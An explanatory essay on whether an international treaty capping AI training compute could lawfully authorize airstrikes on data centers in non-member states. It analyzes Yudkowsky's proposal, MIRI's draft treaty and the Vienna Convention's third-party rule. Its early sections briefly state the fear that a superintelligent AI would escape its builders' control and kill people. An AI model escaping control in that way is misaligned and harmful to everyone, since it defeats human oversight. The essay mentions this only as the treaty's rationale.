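# Enforcing an International AI Compute Treaty by Force Against States That Never Joined

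## The proposal to use force against states outside an AI treaty

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits how much computation anyone may use to train AI systems and controls the chips needed for training. No such treaty exists. The people who propose one mostly want to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some of their proposals would let the treaty's members sabotage or bomb a data center in a country that never joined.

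Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had warned about ASI for two decades, brought the idea to a wide public in a TIME article on March 29, 2023. On the same day, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for far too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI much smarter than humans under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use in training. They would lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get the same result from less computation.

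Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

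Some readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons on countries that refuse to sign. Yudkowsky denied it in an addendum two days later. He meant a conventional strike, after which the country struck might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he saw no reason to give up the taboo on using them first. He also wanted the allies to announce well in advance what they would do, so that no government could miscalculate. In the same addendum, he conceded his critics' point that most international agreements, including those on nuclear nonproliferation, bind only their signatories. He acknowledged that an alliance that declares its intent to strike a non-signatory is doing something "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan. Researchers have since written the idea into a draft treaty,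 under the name "Protective Actions".

### Why one outsider matters, and why the target is computing power

Most treaties are still useful if a few states don't join. A fishing agreement that lacks one coastal state, for example, still saves some fish. Proponents of a compute treaty consider partial participation inadequate because they fear that a sufficiently capable AI would escape its builders' control and kill people everywhere, regardless of where its data center was. If they are right, a treaty that stops nine out of ten such projects does little more than delay the harm.

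An outsider would also weaken the treaty among its members. Companies could move their training to its territory, so Yudkowsky wanted immediate agreements to keep prohibited work from going abroad. Members would see the outsider advance while they held back, and some would be tempted to leave. Yudkowsky said many AI researchers are in the same position, expecting a catastrophe but carrying on because others would continue if they quit. He concluded that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible.

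The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Someone who puts the chance of disaster from a given training run at a few percent may still want a treaty, but has to weigh that risk against the risk of war, possibly with a nuclear power. Even if the premise is right, a country that exceeds the treaty's limit has given other states grounds for alarm, but not proof of a coming catastrophe. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie, so a cautious treaty would set its limit well below the level its drafters think dangerous. Some runs above the limit would then be harmless.

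Proposals target computing power because governments can find it and count it. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, in buildings that use noticeably large amounts of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. Algorithms, by contrast, can be emailed across borders. Computation can also be measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, so a treaty can state its limit as a number.

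Governments already control chips in this way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, as the most advanced that China can buy under license. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department went further with a rule aimed at computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule covers data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). These measures protect one country's lead over another, and nobody negotiated them as a common limit, but they suggest that controlling chips is practicable. The rule on rented computing also suggests a weakness in import controls, since a buyer who cannot import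 a chip may still be able to use one in another country.

### States that never joined, states that left and states that cheat

Suppose a compute treaty is in force, and State N, which never joined it, starts a training run above the treaty's limit. State N's position differs from that of two other kinds of state that the treaty's members might want to stop.

A state that joined the treaty and cheats has broken a promise. It accepted the limit, and probably inspections and penalties too, so the other members can hold it to those terms. A state that withdrew had accepted the same terms, but if the treaty allowed withdrawal and the state followed the procedure, it is no longer bound by them. It is still responsible for any breach it committed while it was a member, and the other members may suspect that it used its membership to collect chips or knowledge before leaving.

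State N has made no promises under the treaty, so nobody can accuse it of a violation, and anyone who wants to bomb its data center needs another justification. The analysis below concerns State N and uses the cheating state and the withdrawing state as comparisons. These comparisons are useful partly because even those states are not automatically open to attack, since a broken treaty does not by itself give the other parties a right to use force.

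A state like State N is commonly called a "non-signatory", the word Yudkowsky used. The term is slightly misleading, because a signature often does not bind a state. With most major treaties, a government signs first and consents to be bound later by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999. A state can also join a treaty it never signed, through accession. Lawyers therefore call a state a "party" if it has consented to be bound and a "non-party" if it has not.

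A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification takes on one modest duty. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. A country that signed a compute treaty and then began an enormous training run while its parliament was still debating ratification might well breach that duty. State N never signed, so it does not have even this duty. The third-party rule fully applies to it, which means the treaty creates no duties for it without its consent.

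### The Charter's rules on force, and the difference between law and right

One treaty, the Charter of the United Nations, does protect State N. Nearly every country is a party to it, and Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. An airstrike on a data center is plainly a use of force, and the protection applies whether or not State N has joined any other treaty.

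The UN Charter's ban on threats is also relevant because Yudkowsky advises the allies to declare their intentions early. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal. An alliance that publicly promised to bomb any outsider's data center could therefore breach the Charter even if it never carried out an attack.

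The Charter has two exceptions to its ban on force. The first, Article 51, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", for the victim and for states that come to its aid. State N has attacked no one, so governments that relied on Article 51 would have to argue that a training run is an armed attack, or will lead to one soon enough for the right to apply already. Lawyers disagree about how far ahead of an attack the right extends.

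The other exception is Chapter VII, under which the UN Security Council may find that a situation threatens international peace and may authorize force in response. State N would be bound by such a decision even though it never joined the compute treaty, because as a UN member it has agreed to accept the Council's decisions. The obstacle is political, since a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. In explaining what he meant, Yudkowsky imagined Russia as the country that refuses to join and builds a large GPU cluster. Russia would veto a resolution against itself, as would any other permanent member, and a smaller State N would be nearly as safe if one of the five protected it.

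All of this concerns legality. Legitimacy, the moral right to decide on force and to use it, is a separate matter, and an act can have one without the other. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict, without the Security Council's authorization, and an independent commission concluded the following year that the campaign had been illegal but legitimate. Conversely, the Council could lawfully authorize a strike on State N while the Council's permanent members continued large training runs of their own, and many people would doubt that it had the moral standing to do so.

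Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in an addendum of March 30, 2023, after critics had described his proposal as a call for violence. He answered that all law ultimately rests on force, and that lawful force is importantly different from unlawful force, even though the lawful side is not always right. He drew a comparison with the police, who may, as a last resort, shoot someone who defies the law and resists arrest.

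The comparison to law enforcement fits a cheating member of the treaty better than it fits State N. A country's criminal law applies to everyone on its territory, whether or not they agreed to it, because a legislature with authority over them made it. No legislature has that kind of authority over State N, so calling the airstrike law enforcement assumes the authority that State N disputes. From State N's point of view, the treaty's members are more like neighbors who agreed on a rule among themselves and then came to enforce it on a household that had not agreed to it. They may have an excellent reason to come if the household is about to burn down the street, but then the danger of fire would be their justification, and they would have to show that it was real. Yudkowsky in 2026 made a further argument from the predictability of such force, which belongs to the moral case for coercion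 without consent.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has agreed to limit training. During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not for ASI. President Donald Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

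Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on November 10. The two sides expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A second report on the speech, ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), says the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

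Trump was blunter on November 19, when he addressed Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, though news reports differ on one word of what he said. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, relied on the White House press pool and has the same wording. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), in Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist" instead of "robust". The second version is aimed more directly at international rules, but a compute treaty would conflict with either. In the same speech, Trump did say that the technology has some bad elements and that governments must manage them carefully.

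China has spoken more favorably of common rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. When he met Trump in Shenzhen, he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither appeal amounts to support for a ceiling on training, and Xi used the same summit to urge wider adoption of AI in industry. The most concrete result of the meeting was an understanding about how armies use AI, which does not limit how powerful a system either country may build. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being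 involved.

Yudkowsky's scenario had the United States, Britain and China acting together against a country that stayed out of the treaty. Under its present policy, however, the United States would itself stay out, and it has the leading AI companies on its territory and a veto in the Security Council.

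## What a draft treaty would allow against outsiders

The most detailed draft of a compute treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues wrote it for governments that have come to fear artificial superintelligence, and they accept that neither the United States nor China yet fears it enough to sign. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to study and revise.

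An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. That version acknowledges that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The rules on outsiders are almost the same in both versions. The largest changes concern which states run the treaty.

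### The limits, and State N's training run

Under the draft, a company in a member state may carry out a training run of less than 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) without asking anyone. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the member state must report it in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the treaty's technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

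Companies had already passed these limits when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives an estimate that about thirty models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger starts and algorithms keep improving, which is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today would therefore produce a model considerably more capable than GPT-4.

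Members must also keep any cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

Suppose that State N has 10,000 chips of this class in one data center, which would have cost it roughly $300 million at that price. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸. State N plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit:

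10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the draft can leave clusters of that size alone. Scher and colleagues assume faster training. Their developer uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as quickly, and keeps the chips at half their top speed.

| Cluster and assumptions | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
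|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, State N's speed | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 chips, Scher and colleagues' speed | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 16 chips, State N's speed | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 16 chips, Scher and colleagues' speed | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |

On either set of assumptions, State N would pass the treaty's limit within three days of starting. Other governments would probably know about the building by then, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would know less about what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one, and power use, heat and network traffic give only some clues about which it is doing. The draft relies on inspectors, cameras and monitoring devices inside the facility for reasonable assurance,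 and State N has agreed to none of these.

### What outsiders lose before anyone uses force

Article I of the draft bars non-parties from owning or operating AI chips, meaning chips that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised them, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Article VI sets a presumption against selling these chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. Parties also need authorization to sell non-parties any other advanced chip, a category that includes the processors in phones and laptops.

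State N could still rent computing power in a member's data center, where the treaty's inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services. It wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to such a country to do prohibited work. The drafters intend many of these measures to give states a reason to join.

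Article I also requires each member to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to prevent ASI development in non-party states. MIRI points out that this does not oblige any member to enforce the ban on outsiders itself. A member that opposed a strike on State N could stay out of it, but could not obstruct it if the strike was reasonable. Suppose that State N's neighbor is a member and closes its airspace to the attacking planes. The attacker could accuse it of impeding a reasonable measure, and the neighbor could reply that bombing was not reasonable. The draft has a procedure for such disputes, but it gives the accused member five days to explain itself, and the attack might be over by then.

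### The presumption that an unauthorized run aims at ASI

Article II defines ASI as an AI so superior to humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would be very hard for a foreign government to show that State N was trying to build such an AI. State N might sincerely say that it wanted a better translation system or help for its scientists.

The draft deals with this difficulty by requiring members to presume that AI development is aimed at ASI if it violates the limits on training and lacks the technical body's explicit authorization. State N cannot get this authorization, because the draft reserves supervised AI work for parties and gives outsiders no way to apply. A group of hospitals in a member state could ask for an exception to train a large medical model. Hospitals in State N could not, and if they trained the model anyway, members would have to treat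 it as an attempt at ASI. State N could not rebut the presumption by explaining the model's purpose, because the draft includes no procedure for doing so. Under the draft, the size of the run is sufficient evidence of its purpose, whether or not it is a reliable indicator.

It is somewhat unclear where the presumption begins, because the wording refers to "the limits described in Article IV", and that article both bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². If the approval requirement counts as a limit, members would have to presume that State N was pursuing ASI even if its run were a thousand times smaller than the one it plans.

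The limits can also change quickly. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council extends it. A run that State N started below the limit could be above it a week later, and the draft does not require anyone to tell State N that the limit has changed.

### Protective Actions

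Article XII contains the power to use force. It starts from the claim that states have a right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that ASI would arrive so fast and do so much harm that defending against it may require pre-emptive action. Whether this claim holds depends on how early the right of self-defence begins. MIRI's *Summary* says both that the agreement "acknowledges" a right of states to conduct narrow attacks on facilities developing ASI and that Article XII "authorizes" members to act. The difference matters for State N because members could use an existing right without any treaty, but if there is no such right, it would have to come from a treaty that State N never agreed to.

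Any member may act alone against a party or non-party if it has "credible evidence" of prohibited activities aimed at ASI, or of an imminent intention to begin them. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the member does not need an inspector, a court or the Executive Council to confirm it. Under Article II, an unauthorized run above 10²⁴ FLOP is presumed to be aimed at ASI, so the member needs no separate evidence of the run's purpose. Because an imminent intention is enough, a member could attack State N's data center before training began.

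Article XII applies to activities "in violation of" several earlier articles, but those articles mostly impose duties on "each Party", so State N cannot violate them. The phrase presumably covers activities that would be violations if a party carried them out, since the text expressly mentions non-parties. On this reading, the article exposes State N to attack for breaking rules that do not bind it.

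Scher and colleagues want members to use force only as a last resort, after trying measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's post on outsiders describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. But the draft waives the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and State N's run would easily qualify. It passes the limit on the third day and ends on the twenty-ninth, and sanctions rarely change a government's policy within a month. The requirement to try milder measures first would therefore restrain members mainly in the years when State N was buying chips and building its data center.

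Once members turn to force, they may sabotage AI development through cyber operations, seize chips, or use military attacks to disable or destroy hardware. These options include bombing State N's data center. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The draft forbids using the danger of ASI as a pretext to take territory, change a regime or extract resources. It also forbids permanent, but not temporary, occupation.

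The attacking member must publish a statement that explains the purpose of the action, identifies its targets, states the conditions for ending it, and commits the member to stop once State N has met them. This is a useful safeguard, but the member may publish the statement when the attack begins, or afterwards if security requires it, so State N might learn what would have satisfied its attackers only after losing the data center. The treaty itself would serve as the kind of advance warning that Yudkowsky wanted, but the draft does not require a specific warning to State N.

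The action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, someone verifies that State N has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or the attacking member decides that the threat has passed.

Members also promise one another not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions, and they agree that an action within the article's terms is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. State N makes no such promise and may well retaliate. Members' promise could still hurt State N, because a friendly state that joins the treaty gives up its freedom to punish an attack on State N or help repel it. To do either, that state would have to argue that the attack broke the article's conditions, for example by killing civilians unnecessarily.

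Scher and colleagues acknowledge that treaties of this kind usually leave such threats implicit. They make the threat explicit because they expect a clear threat to deter better, and because an explicit article can also contain safeguards against abuse. The second reason has some merit, since without Article XII a member determined to attack State N would have no treaty obligation to publish its aims or submit to a review. But a state planning an attack for other reasons could cite the article as justification.

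### Who reviews an attack, and who hears the outsider

After a Protective Action, the Executive Council examines whether the action complied with Article XII. If the Council finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it may call for sanctions on the attacker, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware, or even recommend Protective Actions against the attacker.

The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can censure an attack only if both agree. The United States could therefore block censure of its own attack on State N, and China could do the same. Any other attacker would escape censure as long as one of the two supported it.

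The earlier version was less favorable to the United States and China. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for a Council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected from different regions. The Council decides most matters by majority and reports on each Protective Action to a conference in which every party has one vote. A majority could therefore condemn an American attack over American objections. Any party can also block an amendment by rejecting it, whereas the later version lets the United States and China amend the treaty for everyone.

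Scher and colleagues explain that their arrangement reflects where power over AI lies, and that letting only a few states change the treaty will allow a faster response to events. They leave room for more states to join the Council. A shorter conference version from 2026 keeps the two initial members and the limits on training.

An ordinary member of the treaty, like an outsider, has no vote on the Council, but it does get a hearing. If another state accuses it of cheating, it receives notice and has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser may ask the Council to adjudicate, and if the Council orders an inspection, the accused member has a say in choosing the inspectors. Any member may also file a complaint if another misuses Protective Actions. Article XII does not require an attacker to wait for this process. Scher and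 colleagues only hope that it is fast enough for members to wait.

State N faces the same threat of force without these protections. Only parties can use the disputes procedure, so State N cannot use it to answer an accusation or complain about an attack. The Council may ask a non-party for information, but State N has no right to be asked. If the members appealed to the UN Security Council first, State N could put its case there, because the UN Charter requires the Security Council to invite any UN member that is party to a dispute under discussion. But a member that declared the situation time-sensitive could also skip that appeal.

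### States that leave the treaty

Article XV lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms control treaties. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, place its AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. They fear a state might join, buy chips or build factories with the other members' approval, and then leave to race to build ASI.

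A state that has left the treaty remains subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence suggests that it is working toward ASI. Its position then looks much like State N's because it is a non-party, it has lost access to chips, and any member may attack it. But it accepted Article XV when it joined, so the members can at least argue that it agreed in advance to the consequences of leaving. They have no such agreement to cite against State N, which never had the supervised chips or the hearing that came with membership.

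### A compute cap without Protective Actions

Another published draft also starts its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but includes no power to attack anyone. Its members promise to stop development above the cap within their own jurisdiction and to report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. They must be able to halt a dangerous training run quickly, but the draft doesn't authorize them to do so on another state's territory. It does call for "appropriate measures" of enforcement, a vague phrase that would be hard to read as a right to bomb non-members. A state can leave by giving six months' notice and its reasons, and the draft provides for no action against it afterwards.

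Under that treaty, State N could keep buying chips, because the draft bans transfers of AI systems above the cap but not of chips. The UN Charter alone would determine whether anyone could use force against State N. The members could take the matter to the Security Council. If a permanent member vetoed action there, the treaty members would have 29 days to change State N's mind by other means.

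## Why a treaty does not bind states outside it

MIRI's draft contains a power to attack State N, and the draft without Protective Actions does not. For State N, the difference is smaller than it looks because of the third-party rule. Under this rule, set out in Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither rights nor duties for a third State (a non-party) "without its consent".

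The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, and neither the United States nor France has joined it. The third-party rule still binds them because it is also customary law, and it is much older than the Convention. Lawyers often quote it in Latin as *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, or "agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties".

If one state has joined two conflicting treaties and another has joined only one of them, Article 30 of the Convention provides that the treaty they share governs relations between them. State N and its attacker share the UN Charter, so the Charter's ban on force applies between them whatever the compute treaty permits. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations also prevail over its obligations under any other agreement.

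### The Free Zones case

The leading judgment on the rule concerns customs duties around Geneva. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, a group of treaties created free zones next to the city, in territory that is now French, by setting the customs line back from the border. In 1919 the victors of the First World War wrote in Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles that these arrangements no longer suited present conditions, and that France and Switzerland should settle the zones' status between themselves. France argued that the article had abolished the zones, or at least obliged Switzerland to help abolish them, although Switzerland was not a party to the treaty.

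The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Switzerland in *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932). It read Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles as leaving the zones in place. It added that even if the article had abolished them, the article would not have bound Switzerland "except to the extent to which that country accepted it". The Swiss government had accepted the article in a note of May 5, 1919, but in the same note it refused to give up the zones. France had to pull back its customs line by the beginning of 1934.

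The Court had already decided the case on the wording of Article 435, so its statement about non-parties was only a second ground for the result. Lawyers nevertheless accept the statement as a correct account of the rule, and it fits State N closely. The victors of a world war could not use a treaty among themselves to take a customs privilege away from Switzerland. A compute treaty's members would be trying to take away something much more important, the right not to be bombed, which they have promised to respect in the UN Charter.

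### Equal states and the need for consent

The rule rests on the idea that states are legally equal, so none can legislate for another. Chief Justice John Marshall explained this in *The Antelope*, an 1825 U.S. Supreme Court case about Africans aboard a captured slave ship, whom the consuls of Spain and Portugal claimed as their subjects' property. Marshall thought the slave trade contrary to natural law, but he reasoned that all the trading nations had practised it for centuries, so each had a right to continue. A right that everyone held by common consent could be lost only by consent. "Russia and Geneva have equal rights," he wrote, and a nation could therefore give up the trade for its own people but not for anyone else's. The Court let Spanish claimants take some of the captives as slaves.

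That outcome shows how harmful the rule can be, since it protects a state's freedom even when the state uses it badly. But letting treaties bind outsiders could also do harm. State N and two allies could sign a treaty that required every country to sell them chips and let them attack any country that refused. Nobody would think that treaty bound the United States. A compute treaty might have a hundred members and a much better purpose, but under the third-party rule neither would make it binding on State N.

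Members that agree in advance not to complain when other members strike their data centers may have waived their own right to object, although lawyers dispute how far a state can consent to force. But they cannot waive State N's right. The clause in MIRI's draft that a Protective Action is not aggression therefore does not bind State N, which could still treat the airstrike as an armed attack, defend itself, ask other non-members for help and demand compensation.

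Soon after Yudkowsky's TIME article, one reader made a similar point online, objecting that Yudkowsky wanted to attack countries whether or not they had signed, and that this "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Another replied that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly flouted it would surely expect retaliation from its members, perhaps even military force. That prediction may be right, but the convention does not authorize such an attack. Its members may complain to the UN Security Council, but they would need some other justification for bombing an outsider's laboratory. A third reader could think of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory except defence pacts such as NATO, whose members act after someone has attacked one of them. Proponents cannot justify a strike on State N as enforcement of the treaty, though some strikes might still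 be lawful on other grounds.

### Accepting a rule without joining the treaty

Lawyers largely accept the principle of consent. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention, also wrote a matching article for treaties with international organizations. Its members argued mainly about the principle's consequences and exceptions, according to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on that article.

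Article 35 of the Vienna Convention provides one exception: a non-party takes on an obligation if the treaty's parties intend this and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. If State N wanted to rent computing power from the members and signed a letter promising to keep its training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP, that promise would bind it. But the members could hold it only to what it had accepted, as with Switzerland's note of 1919, and a letter about the limit would not be consent to an airstrike. Under Article 37, changing State N's obligation would normally also require State N's agreement, so the Director-General could not lower its limit overnight.

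A state outside a treaty does not take on an obligation by staying silent, but it can gain a right that way, because Article 36 presumes that a state assents to a right a treaty offers it. A state that uses such a right must meet the conditions attached to it. If the compute treaty lets outsiders use monitored chips, State N must accept the monitoring when it uses them. If it evades the monitoring, the members can cut off its access, but they gain no authority over the data center it built at home.

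If the members obtained State N's written acceptance by threatening to bomb it, the acceptance probably would not bind State N. Article 52 of the Convention makes a treaty void if it was obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force, and the same reasoning should apply to a written acceptance, which is in effect a small separate agreement. An acceptance obtained through a chip embargo could be binding, because the conference that adopted the Convention condemned economic coercion in a declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty.

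### When treaty rules become customary law

Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule becomes customary law and then binds states that never joined. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to hold West Germany to a method of drawing boundaries set out in a convention that it had signed but not ratified, and the Court refused. It looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including among the states whose interests the rule especially affected, and for evidence that states followed the rule because they thought the law required it.

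A limit on training would have trouble meeting this test while State N and countries like it were building large data centers. Such a limit especially affects states with many chips, so their refusal would count heavily against the claim that a custom existed. Most lawyers also accept that a state is exempt from a custom if it objects from the start and keeps objecting, unless the rule is a peremptory norm. A custom could form if nearly every country observed the limit for decades, but State N could probably stay outside it by protesting early.

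Even if the treaty's compute limit became customary law, that would only create a duty not to exceed it. A right to bomb states that exceed it would be a separate rule, which would need its own state practice and acceptance as law despite the UN Charter's prohibition on force. States wronged by a breach of customary law may take countermeasures that do not involve force. Some customary duties already bind states outside the treaty, but a breach of those duties would not by itself give other states a right to use force either.

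### Regimes said to hold against everyone

Some treaties that settle the status of a place seem to affect states that never joined them. Lawyers call these "objective regimes". In 1856, after the Crimean War, Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands, which lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. Sweden was not a party. After Finland became independent and kept the islands, three jurists advised the League of Nations in 1920 that the ban served a general European interest. They concluded that Sweden could insist on it and that any state holding the islands had to respect it.

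The Åland Islands settlement is the best precedent for a treaty that binds all states, but it does little to support enforcement against State N. Russia owned the islands in 1856 when it agreed not to fortify them, and Finland later received them with that restriction attached. Nobody who ruled State N's territory ever agreed to limit computing there. The precedent would apply better to a region that broke away from a member state and took over a monitored data center.

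Article X of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty resembles the article on outsiders in MIRI's draft. Each party must make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to prevent anyone from acting in Antarctica against the treaty's principles. The twelve states that negotiated the treaty plainly hoped it would govern the whole world's conduct on the continent, but Article X places its duty on the parties, and its reference to the Charter rules out an unlawful attack. In practice the parties have relied on persuasion. Malaysia criticized the treaty at the United Nations for years and then joined it in 2011. Most countries also recognize no one's sovereignty in Antarctica, whereas State N's data center is on its own territory.

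The International Law Commission considered a general rule for such regimes. In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer in charge of drafting, proposed that a treaty could create rights and obligations in the general interest for a particular region, waterway or area of sea. A state outside the treaty that did not protest within a set number of years would count as accepting them. The Commission dropped the idea because it doubted governments would agree to it and thought customary law and the rules on rights for outside states already explained the known cases.

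Even Waldock's rule would not have bound State N. It required any state with authority over the territory to be a party to the treaty or consent to the provision, and other states could avoid it by objecting in time. It also covered places rather than activities, so it was a poor model for a worldwide limit on a technology. A proponent of the compute treaty would have to defend a much more ambitious rule than the one governments were expected to reject in 1964.

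### The UN Charter's clause on non-members

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-member states follow the Charter's principles as far as international peace and security require. Although this appears to extend a treaty to outsiders, the article gives the task to the UN, so a group of states with its own treaty cannot rely on it. Those principles also include the ban on force, which would protect a non-member as well as restrain it. State N is a UN member, so the article does not apply to it, and the Security Council's power over State N rests on that state's own consent.

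Proponents have a somewhat better argument in a 1949 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The UN wanted to claim compensation from Israel, which was not yet a member, for the murder of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem. The Court advised that the fifty founding states, as the vast majority of the international community, could create an organization whose legal existence even non-members had to recognize. The body that runs a nearly universal compute treaty might claim the same status. But recognition would only let that body take steps such as bringing legal claims against State N. The Court did not suggest that fifty states could make rules for the others or authorize attacks on them.

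### States that agreed to force in advance

Some states have agreed by treaty that others may intervene on their territory. Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its Assembly of heads of state decides to. The right covers only members, so it did not apply to Morocco until Morocco joined the Union in 2017.

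The African Union has been cautious about intervening even in its member states. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was spreading, and threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi refused, and in January 2016 the Assembly declined to send the force without the government's consent.

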